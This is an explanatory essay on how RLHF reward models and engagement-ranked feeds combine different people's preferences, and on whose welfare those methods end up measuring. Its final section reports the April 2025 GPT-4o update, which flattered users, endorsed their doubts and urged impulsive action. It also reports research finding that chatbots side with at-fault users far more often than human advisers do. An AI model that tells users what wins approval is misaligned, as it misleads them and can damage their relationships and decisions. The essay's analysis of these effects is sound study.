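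A developer could instead measure everyone's utility against a commodity, as *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) does. A difference of t in a person's utility then means the value to that person of t more units of the commodity. If Ana would wait 20 extra seconds for a brief answer and Ben would wait 30 for a long one, the developer can compare their gains in seconds without assuming anything about noise. But an extra second of waiting may be worse for Ana than for Ben. The paper accepts a limit of this kind and doesn't claim that comparable utilities reflect what each person feels.

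### One score for both users

Brief answers win 90% of Ana's comparisons and 20% of Ben's, so they win 55% overall if the two supply equal numbers of choices to a pooled reward model. The model then scores brief answers 0.20 higher than long ones, which is the log-odds of 55%. It favours brief answers whether or not Ben's noise is twice Ana's, but if it is, average utility favours long answers.

Even with equal noise, a pooled win rate of 55% does not determine the size of the average advantage. For Ana and Ben, the average advantage is (2.20 − 1.39)/2 = 0.41. It is 0.20 for two people who each pick brief answers 55% of the time, and 2.36 if one person picks them 99.9% of the time and the other 10.1%. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a general version of this. With only two annotators and two answers, no algorithm can guarantee an estimate within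 any fixed distance of their average utilities, even given the exact pooled win rates.

With more than two answers, pooled training follows the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. The *Borda score* of an answer is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. Halpern and colleagues present a short proof that an idealised pooled reward model ranks answers by Borda score. In the idealised case, the model is trained on unlimited comparisons, both answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool, and the model can give each answer any score.

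Write r(y) for the score of answer y and σ for the logistic function, so the model predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) brings no further improvement. Calculus shows that this happens only when the predicted and actual win rates of y, averaged over its rivals, are equal:

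average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z) = Borda score of y.

The left side depends on y only through r(y) and rises whenever r(y) rises. So one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward score.

Borda scores always produce a ranking, even when majority preferences form a circle. If Ana, Ben and Chloe always choose according to the rankings in the earlier example, brief beats medium, medium beats long, and long beats brief, each two thirds of the time. Every style then has a Borda score of one half, so the model scores all three equally and predicts a 50% win rate in each pair. Dong and colleagues analyse the same pattern. A win rate of two thirds requires a score gap of 0.69, but the three gaps around a circle must add up to zero, so no set of scores can match all three win rates. They also find that these conflicts can be more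 common in a reward model that distinguishes more finely between answers.

### A minority with strong preferences

Pooling can also favor the answer with the lower average utility even when everyone's choices are equally noisy. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B by one unit, and 30% prefer B to A by four.

| Group | Share | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
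| Mild preference for A | 70% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Strong preference for B | 30% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone (average) | 100% | −0.5 | 51.7% |

A wins slightly more than half of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although average utility favours B by 0.5. Stronger preferences in the minority would not change this result. The minority already chooses B 98% of the time, and even if it always did, A would win 51.2% of all comparisons. The logistic curve flattens at its ends, so a very strong preference changes the choice frequency little more than a fairly strong one does.

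The score gap is only 0.07, but later training can magnify it. In Halpern and colleagues' account, an ideal training run multiplies the language model's probability of giving an answer by an exponential function of that answer's score. If the developer's settings multiply score gaps by 30, A becomes almost eight times as likely relative to B as it was before.

Whether the model has made a mistake depends on the noise assumption. Suppose the minority prefer B by only one unit but make errors a quarter as large. They would still choose B 98% of the time, but average utility would favour A by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the pooled model would have chosen correctly. Nobody could distinguish the two cases using the comparisons alone.

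The ranking of A and B can also depend on which other answers annotators see. For example, the pool might include an answer C that the majority puts four units below B and the minority puts halfway between A and B. A then beats C in 73% of comparisons, and B beats C in 95%. If all three answers are equally common in the pool, the Borda score is 0.58 for A and 0.64 for B, so B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This breaks Arrow's independence condition, even though B happens to have the higher average utility.

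The order of A and B changes only if C makes up more than about 7% of the pool. A language model may produce many paraphrases of C, and each adds to C's share. Procaccia and colleagues show that standard training is sensitive to such near-duplicates. They propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, which makes the scores more stable. Their method still fits one set of scores to everyone's choices, so it doesn't affect the comparison between people.

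### Bounds on the loss from pooling

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses *distortion* to measure how bad the result can be. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve to the average utility that the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may end up with half the average utility they could have had.

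They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses x over y with probability σ(β × [u(x) − u(y)]). The number β, which is the inverse of the noise term, is the same for all users. For a β of any size, they prove that if each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

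The proof uses a small minority who get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from the rest. Everyone else gets 0 from that answer and a tiny utility from each of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every comparison splits evenly, which means a training method cannot distinguish the minority's preferred answer from the others. That answer still has the highest average utility, because the minority's strong preference falls on the flat part of the logistic curve, where a stronger preference barely changes how often people choose an answer.

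The table gives their results for large values of β. Nash learning is an alternative to RLHF that looks for a model whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted model.

| Method | Distortion if the trained model may move any distance from the original | Distortion if it must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, and has no limit if the answers in a pair are not drawn independently |
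| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

For example, they suppose that a user picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.60, and Nash learning has a distortion of at most 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. For RLHF with no limit on movement, their formula gives at most about 5.5.

Using average utility as the standard already involves comparing welfare between people. If Ben's noise is twice Ana's, a common β records his gains at half their size. A training method with a distortion of 1, the best possible, would then maximise a total in which his welfare counts for half as much as hers. The distortion ratio also depends on where zero is set. Average utilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a ratio of 2, but adding 0.3 to everyone's utilities lowers it to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 without changing anyone's choices. Gölz and colleagues'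 results therefore limit how much welfare can be lost by pooling once a developer has adopted a common scale, but they give no reason to adopt one.

### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the ranking by average utility from the same pooled data. They first show that standard training produces scores proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities, provided that utilities are linear in the features of an answer and the differences between paired answers are normally distributed. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they pick a given answer from a pair. Someone who picks an answer 73% of the time has a variance of 0.197 on that pair, and someone who picks it 98% of the time has a variance of about 0.02. People who pick the same answer nearly every time,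 perhaps because they care most, therefore get the least weight.

Standard training penalises a reward model according to how improbable it made each recorded choice. The proposed alternative, the sign estimator, counts only whether the chosen answer had the higher score, and selects the scores that get the most choices right. For any two answers, this means giving the higher score to the one chosen more often, where possible.

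The majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. If two answers then have equal average utility, these differences cancel and people's choices split evenly. If one answer has a higher average, the split shifts in its favor.

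Ana and Ben meet this condition, because two equally represented people are always equally far from their average, one above and one below. The 70/30 population doesn't meet it, because its average is −0.5, and 70% of people are 1.5 units above that while the other 30% are 3.5 units below. The sign estimator selects A, the majority's choice, as standard training does.

Aouad and colleagues also tested the method on simulated users calibrated to real people, without requiring symmetry. The fitted scores disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of pairs, down from 12%. The researchers could measure this because they knew the simulated users' utilities. With real annotators, they would again need to assume that everyone's errors have the same distribution, as in their model. The sign estimator can correct a bias in how pooled training adds up people's utilities, but comparing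 those utilities between people still depends on the equal-noise assumption.

### Separate noise for each annotator

Some researchers drop the equal-noise assumption. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual approach, which gives each annotator a number βᵢ for reliability or expertise:

chance that i chooses x over y = σ(βᵢ × [r(x) − r(y)]).

The reliability βᵢ varies between people, who all share the same reward r. Suppose another user, Dana, picks brief answers over long ones 75% of the time. Her log-odds are 1.10, half of Ana's. The equal-noise model and the reliability model predict her choices equally well. The first implies that she gains half as much as Ana from brief answers. The second implies that brief answers are worth the same to both and that Dana's choices are twice as noisy.

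This works when annotators are trying to judge the same fact. In an example that Liu, Shi and Sun take from PRISM, a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One answer named Jacob Zuma and another named Cyril Ramaphosa, who held the office at the time. Someone who preferred the first answer had probably made a mistake, so it makes sense to give their choices less weight. Ben, however, isn't making a mistake when he picks long answers. If the shared reward is higher for brief ones, the model can fit his 80% only with a negative βᵢ, which treats him as someone who tends to choose the worse answer.

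Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict reliability from background information such as age and gender, and interpret negative reliability as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. They show that the data cannot separate reliability from reward unless one part of the reliability formula is fixed in advance. Otherwise, doubling everyone's reliability and halving all the rewards would give the same predictions. Fixing that part gives the shared reward a unit, but it does not test whether the reward is the same for Ana, Dana and Ben.

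*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises earlier methods for tying an annotator's reliability to the overall situation rather than to the particular answers being compared. Tying reliability to the answers could reduce the influence of choices that reflect a known bias. But this approach still treats differences between people as departures from a correct ranking, so it has no separate measures of Ana's and Ben's welfare to compare. These methods avoid the comparison only by assuming that an answer is worth the same to everyone.

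A developer can avoid comparing welfare between people by fitting a separate reward function for each person. But adding these functions together reintroduces the comparison, because each one is measured in units of that person's noise. Liu, Shi and Sun write that the main challenge for statisticians is deciding whether to estimate average utility, the utility of a subgroup or an individual, or some robust combination. Statisticians would still have to make that decision even with more accurate models of individual annotators.

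### Choices without a stable preference

All of these methods assume that annotators' choices reveal preferences they already hold. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails, especially for judgments about values. They cite political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

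Noise in the Bradley-Terry model can represent some of this. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it. They object that random utility models do not separate this case from two others, in which the annotator has no preference at all or responds steadily to something irrelevant, such as wording or the order of the answers. Someone who nearly always picks the answer with more bullet points has very high log-odds, which count as a large stake in the model.

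Their remedy includes checking whether people respond consistently to equivalent questions, and excluding inconsistent responses or giving them less weight. In the dataset of harm ratings, removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's classification for 18.6% of prompts.

But a consistency check has the same limitation as the choice frequencies. If Ana and Ben each face the same pair twice and their errors are independent, Ana makes the same choice both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and Ben does so with probability 68%. A developer who required 75% would keep her and exclude him. If Ben is inconsistent because he has little at stake, excluding him takes little from the total. If his choices are twice as noisy as hers, the developer has excluded the person with more to gain. Ghafouri and colleagues want to keep weak and partly formed preferences, so they would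 not have to apply a single cutoff. Still, any rule for discounting inconsistent people affects whose welfare counts, and the choices alone can't show whether the discount is right.

Consistent choices may also fail to reflect a person's welfare. An annotator who reliably prefers answers that flatter them would pass every repeat test, even if more critical answers would do them more good.

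## Engagement as a measure of what users gain

Users of a social media feed (a ranked list of posts) mostly just read and scroll, whereas annotators know that someone is asking for their judgment. The feed's operator treats what users do as evidence of what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes two such systems. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether a user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

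### From predictions to total minutes

Suppose a simple feed scores each post from only two such predictions:

score = expected viewing minutes + w × chance of a reply.

The weight w is the number of viewing minutes that the operator counts as equal to one reply. The operator's model predicts that Ana will view a political argument for one minute, with a 10% chance of replying, and a science explainer for three minutes, with a 1% chance of replying. If w is 10, the explainer ranks first, with a score of 3.1 to the argument's 2. If w is 30, the argument ranks first, with a score of 4 to the explainer's 3.3.

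The predictions differ between users, but Ana and Ben have to share one weight, w. Suppose the operator knows how long each would use the feed per day under either value of w.

| | Minutes if w is 10 | Minutes if w is 30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Ben | 30 | 29 | −1 |
| Total | 70 | 75 | +5 |

An operator who maximises total minutes sets w at 30. If minutes measured welfare equally well for both people, Ana's gain would be six times Ben's loss. But Ben reads the feed on a half-hour train ride, and he would put his phone away early only if the feed became much worse. If the same change in welfare affects his minutes less than one sixth as much as Ana's, he loses more than she gains.

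This is the problem of unequal slopes again, with minutes in place of rating points. Ana gets extra influence if her use responds strongly to the ranking, perhaps because she has more free time or finds it harder to stop. Heavy use alone does not give her extra influence. If Ben read for exactly 30 minutes whatever the feed contained, his welfare would have no effect on the operator's choice.

Likes are not tied to free time in the same way, but they depend on what other people have liked. In an experiment in *Beyond Likes* (Wu and Zhao, 2025), showing people popularity scores made them more likely to conform to those scores when selecting comments. So if a feed displays like counts, some of Ana's likes may be a response to Ben's.

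### When more use means less welfare

The table also treats Ana's six extra minutes as a gain. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question this with the example of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. They assume that the operator, like the host, has good intentions. The operator wants to maximise users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour.

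The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as what the user actually wants. The user sees one item after another, and each is worth v on average to the considered self while it is interested. Spending the same time on something else would be worth W. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q. Otherwise it loses interest and gains nothing from further items.

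The impulsive self finds each item appealing with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's *moreishness*. When it does, the user automatically continues to the next item, even if the considered self wants to stop.

A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the considered self is done, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net benefit of v − W. The second lasts for as long as the impulsive self keeps going, which is p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs the user W, because they get nothing from the item and give up the alternative. Adding the two phases gives

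expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The considered self also decides whether to open the feed. It anticipates both phases, so the user stays away if the expected net utility is negative. The table gives an example in which v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
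| Holds the considered self's interest for longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Appeals to the impulsive self | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Appeals to it slightly more | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

An operator who sees visits grow from 10 items to 19 cannot tell from their length whether the user's net utility has risen to 19 or fallen to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the highest engagement gives the user a net utility of zero. If the operator keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement will rise until the user suddenly quits.

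Some moreishness can be good for users if more tempting items are also more valuable. Suppose v is 2 + p instead of 2. As p rises from zero to about 0.68, the average visit grows from 10 items to about 12, and net utility rises from 10 to 14.7. As p rises further, visits keep getting longer but net utility falls, reaching zero when visits average 29.5 items. Engagement therefore rises with welfare only until p reaches about 0.68, and an observer can't tell from the length of visits alone when p has passed that point.

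Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. If p is zero, q is 0.95 and v is 1.3, the user views 20 items and gets a net utility of only 6. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Ana has the same problem when she has to search a long answer for the line she needs. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's welfare.

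They suggest using surveys to find out which situation a service is in. If users report more satisfaction after longer visits up to a point and less after that, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. However, differences in how people use the rating scale could mislead an operator who pools these surveys. Suppose Ana makes long visits and rates them all highly, while Ben makes short visits and rates them cautiously. The pooled data may then show satisfaction rising with visit length, even if both are less satisfied after their own longer visits.

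The model's results also depend on what counts as welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues give no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment once the considered self is ready to stop. A hedonist would count any pleasure the user gets from items viewed after that point, and might conclude that the moreish feed does less harm than the table shows.

### The same minutes with different rewards

Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people differ in what tempts them against their better judgment. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) builds such differences into a related model. In it, a user's considered self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. Of the two kinds of item, one holds everyone's attention longer, but only some users get more out of it.

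Suppose Ana and Ben each spend ten minutes on a tempting item and four on a plain one. Ben benefits more from the tempting items and Ana from the plain ones. If both engage with every item, their logs are identical, and an operator who maximises minutes gives both of them tempting items.

If considered preferences are what count, minutes meet the consistency condition for Ben but not for Ana. Dividing by the right slope could correct a person's ratings, but dividing by a positive number can't correct Ana's minutes, because she spends more minutes when she switches to items that do less for her.

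The relationship between engagement and what a user gains can change even for one person. In Shirali's example, a user wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Listening to the singer for a long time is a bad sign during work but may be a good one in the evening.

Ana could try to correct the operator by skipping tempting items. If she always accepts plain items, the operator expects four minutes from each. It expects less than that from a tempting item only if she accepts fewer than 40% of them. She still gets some benefit from tempting items, so skipping them means giving up that benefit now for a better feed later. Shirali finds that this strategy is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Others end up with what the algorithm's objective favours. A small extra signal, such as a button that takes a click and has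 no other benefit, makes steering the feed much easier.

Engagement is harder to interpret when users act partly to influence what they are shown later. A user who skips an item may expect nothing from it, or she may be giving up a small benefit to change what she sees next. The operator's data then depend on her patience as well as her welfare.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

These models show how use and welfare could diverge. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether they do on Twitter. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

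Users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political tweets. Randomised experiments at Twitter had found that the ranked timeline increased the time people spent on the platform. An operator who took that extra time as evidence of benefit would therefore have judged the ranked timeline more favourably than users did when asked directly, and would have reached the opposite conclusion from them about political tweets.

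The emotional effects were larger. Tweets in the ranked timeline expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and readers felt 0.27 standard deviations angrier. Among political tweets, the figures were 0.75 and 0.37. But readers also felt slightly happier overall, by 0.12 standard deviations. Anger is also not always a loss of welfare, since Ana may want to know about an injustice even though it upsets her. People's answers about which tweets they wanted are more relevant here because they allow for such reasons.

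Each participant judged both sets of tweets, so a habit of answering "yes" to everything would not favour either set. But averaging across participants still compares people. Milli and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, so the average treats each step as equally important to everyone. Some users may have liked the ranked political tweets much more than the recent ones, while a larger number liked them slightly less.

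Results varied between left-leaning and right-leaning users for one outcome, their feelings about their own side. The ranked timeline improved these feelings on average, but Milli and colleagues found no significant effect among left-leaning users. For both groups, the timeline contained more partisan and hostile tweets and worsened feelings about the other side.

The study covered only one platform at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. It also asked people to judge each tweet separately, although a few memorable tweets might determine how someone feels about a whole session.

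### Asking users instead

If clicks are a poor guide, the operator could rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each participant rated highest out of the roughly twenty they had judged. The resulting timeline contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranking, and readers felt happier.

It also contained fewer tweets from the other political side, which explained almost all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility fell mainly towards the reader's own side and stayed about the same towards the other side. This may be bad for public debate, but it need not be a mistake about the reader's welfare, since Ana may be better off without insults aimed at people like her. Ranking by stated preference could therefore serve each user better and still harm people who never see the feed.

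Milli and colleagues reduced the problem with a small change. When a user rated several tweets equally, the researchers favored those that did not express hostility to the other side, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving users more tweets from their own side. The researchers note that their pool of twenty tweets may have contained few civil posts from the other side.

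Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured stated preferences differently. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources but did not engage significantly more with such posts in the first feed.

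The study cannot show how common this gap is, because its final sample had only 20 people and Kim and colleagues excluded anyone without a gap to learn how people explain it. They also defined quality mainly by the reliability of the source. A person's preference for reliable news may reflect what they think people *ought* to read, and it does not establish that that person would be better off reading it.

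In a second part of the study, participants arranged a feed for one of three imaginary people, such as a young activist. Kim and colleagues chose this indirect task partly so that participants would be less tempted to give respectable answers. The feeds contained about as wide a mix of political views as one ranked by engagement. That seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' result, but these participants chose posts for an imaginary person rather than for themselves, and 30% of them were political independents.

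Asking users has a further limit. Everyone has ten coins, so we can learn that Ana cares more about reliable sources than about entertainment, but not that she cares more about her feed than Ben does about his. An operator who added up coins across users would be using a normalisation much like the one Schick proposed.

Asking users what they want yields far less data than recording their engagement. Milli and colleagues observe that platforms rarely have users' stated preferences, so engagement remains the main target for ranking. The operator could ask some users and predict everyone else's answers from their behaviour. But in Shirali's model, users with opposite interests can behave identically, and these predictions couldn't tell them apart.

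### Paying people to leave

Researchers can also test whether use benefits people by paying some of them to stop. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked each person for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. They then randomly assigned the 61% who named less than $102 either to deactivate for $102 or to carry on as usual.

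Deactivating Facebook freed an hour a day for the average participant. People reported spending more time with friends and family and watching television alone. An index of well-being, which included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues put this at 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy. About 80% of those who deactivated agreed that it had been good for them. Several weeks later, they were using Facebook's mobile app 22% less than the control group.

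People who deactivated also knew less about recent news, by 0.19 standard deviations. Their improvement in well-being was not statistically significant when measured through brief daily text messages.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger pair of experiments from the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited people who were willing to deactivate for $25 a week. In each experiment, one group stayed off the platform for the six weeks before the election, while the control group stayed off for only the first of those weeks. Participants then said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, but Meta could not block publication.

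| Experiment | Participants | Change in well-being or emotional state | What replaced the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 2,743 before exclusions | +0.09 standard deviations | More offline activity, according to participants |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | +0.060 standard deviations | Mostly other smartphone apps |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | +0.041 standard deviations | Other smartphone apps |

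The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Even the Facebook effect is small compared with the average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations they cite for psychological interventions.

A small average can hide larger effects on individuals. If 60% of users improved by 0.3 standard deviations and 40% got worse by the same amount, the average would be 0.06, the same as the Facebook result. The researchers found signs of variation. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35, and it was larger for people without a college degree and for undecided voters. The Instagram effect seemed to come from women under 25. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the patterns need confirmation. If they are real, an hour on Instagram does not reflect the same change in welfare for a 20-year-old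 woman as for a 50-year-old man.

The experiments also left out many of the people who value these platforms most. The 2018 comparison excluded the 39% who wanted at least $102 to leave, and the later study included only people who would accept $25 a week. Heavy users who would suffer most from leaving may have been benefiting from the platforms.

The experiments measure the effect of removing all of someone's use, but an operator deciding how to rank posts needs to know the effect of a smaller change, which might add six minutes to forty. The first forty could be good for Ana and the last six bad, or the other way round. The 2020 experiments also mostly compare Facebook and Instagram with other apps, not with life offline. If Ana's extra minutes on one feed replace minutes on a worse one, she may be better off even though neither feed does her any good.

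The operator could not replace these experiments by checking whether heavy users are less happy. In the 2018 study, the correlation between use and well-being suggested far larger effects than the experiment found. In the 2020 data, standard methods without random assignment were wrong in unpredictable directions. Unhappy people may use social media more, or busy and contented people may use it less, so the correlation can arise even if time on social media has no effect on well-being.

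The results also raise a question about Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the considered self never opens a feed that it expects to make things worse, and its expectations are correct on average. If many people feel better after leaving Facebook, then either they had misjudged its effect on them, or they used it for something that happiness surveys don't measure, such as keeping up with the news.

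### What people would accept to give it up

Economists often measure the benefit of a service by its *consumer surplus*, the value people get from it beyond what they pay. For a free service, the surplus is roughly the smallest payment a person would accept to go without it. After weighting the 2018 sample to resemble American Facebook users, Allcott and colleagues found that the median payment for four weeks without Facebook was $100 and the mean was $180. Multiplying the mean by about 172 million users gives a surplus of $31 billion for the four weeks.

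At the end of the experiment, the researchers again asked people how much they would want to be paid to stay off Facebook, this time for another four weeks. Deactivation had lowered these amounts by up to 14%, which suggests that some people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. But a 14% reduction would still leave a surplus of about $27 billion. People who had just spent a month without Facebook, and mostly thought it had been good for them, still wanted substantial sums to stay off it.

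Allcott and colleagues do not decide which measure should take priority. They cite research suggesting that well-being surveys miss part of what people are trying to achieve, and other research showing that the sums people name are easy to manipulate. Desire theorists would probably give more weight to those sums, and hedonists to the reported feelings.

The $31 billion total is also not a reliable estimate of what users would lose if Facebook closed, because each person named a price for leaving while almost everyone else stayed. Ana may want $100 because Ben and her other friends would still be making plans on Facebook without her. If they all left together, she might need much less. Allcott and colleagues caution that removing a large share of users would probably have different effects.

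There is also evidence that ranking by predicted behaviour can benefit people. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantial gains in consumer surplus over a bestseller ranking, although some people gained much more than others. Choosing what to buy usually takes more thought than scrolling to the next post, so behaviour is probably a better guide to considered preferences when people shop. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion that engagement works well as a measure when the content isn't very moreish.

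Uğurel and Yabe warn that similar behaviour does not imply similar welfare. Two people who visit the same places may differ greatly in how they weigh the enjoyment against the journey. Uğurel and Yabe propose that a system should recommend an outing only if the benefit to the person is likely to outweigh the burden of getting there, or if the person is unlikely to wish they had chosen for themselves. Their evidence comes from a simulation, in which they know every traveller's utility because they programmed it.

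Consumer surplus improves on minutes because it can fall when someone spends longer on a service that is worth less to them. But adding it up across people assumes that a dollar represents the same amount of welfare for everyone, the kind of assumption Robbins criticised. The mean of $180 is well above the median of $100 because a minority asked for large sums, and they account for much of the total. Some of them may get more out of Facebook, while others may have enough money that $100 makes little difference to them. If Ana is rich and wants $400 to leave, and Ben is poor and would leave for $50, the total counts her loss as eight times his, even if both would miss their friends equally.

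## User approval of chatbots and its effects on users

Chatbot developers can record whether users approve of answers, as well as how long they stay. Users can press a thumbs-up button when they like an answer, and developers sometimes show them two answers side by side and ask which is better. In April 2025, signals of this kind led OpenAI to misjudge an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, began to withdraw it three days later, and published two posts about what had gone wrong.

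### The GPT-4o update

The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains a model to increase a score that combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

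The effect of a new signal depends on its weight. Suppose that

total reward = main score + w × chance of a thumbs-up.

Ana has quarrelled with her sister and asks the chatbot who was at fault. A candid answer has a main score of 3 and a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer has a main score of 2.5 and an 85% chance. The expected reward is the main score plus w times the chance of a thumbs-up. If w is 1, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 3.6 compared with 3.35. If w is 3, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 5.05 compared with 4.8.

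OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the GPT‑4o update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the effect because it can favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may explain only part of the result. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, gives a simpler explanation, that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

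Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one. Such tests compare thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and this one suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update based on users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

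Neither post reports how much approval rose in the A/B test or how many people the update harmed. The episode shows that approval can rise after a change the developer itself considers harmful, but it is only one case. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the release, when it concluded that something was wrong.

### What a thumbs-up compares

A developer who averages thumbs ratings gives every rating the same weight. Ana's thumbs-up for an answer that saves her a minute counts as much as Ben's for an answer that keeps him from a serious mistake. This resembles Schick's proposal to give everyone's utilities the same range, except that here the range applies to each rating, so people who rate more often have more influence. If Ana and Ben use the chatbot equally often, but she rates half of her conversations and he rates one in twenty, her ratings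 together carry ten times the weight of his.

Users also rate an answer before they experience its consequences. If the chatbot tells Ana that her sister was to blame, she may feel better and press thumbs-up, while the effect on the quarrel appears only weeks later. Her rating could still account for that effect if she predicted it correctly. But the answer may itself have changed her prediction, for example by convincing her that her sister will soon apologise, in which case her approval is based on a belief that the chatbot gave her.

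This is a different problem from scale use, because it can arise even when Ana is the only user. To investigate it, researchers need to measure some outcome separately from her opinion of the answer.

### Flattering answers and willingness to make amends

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both users' approval of chatbots and the chatbots' effects on them. They first tested how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than human advisers. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

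The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

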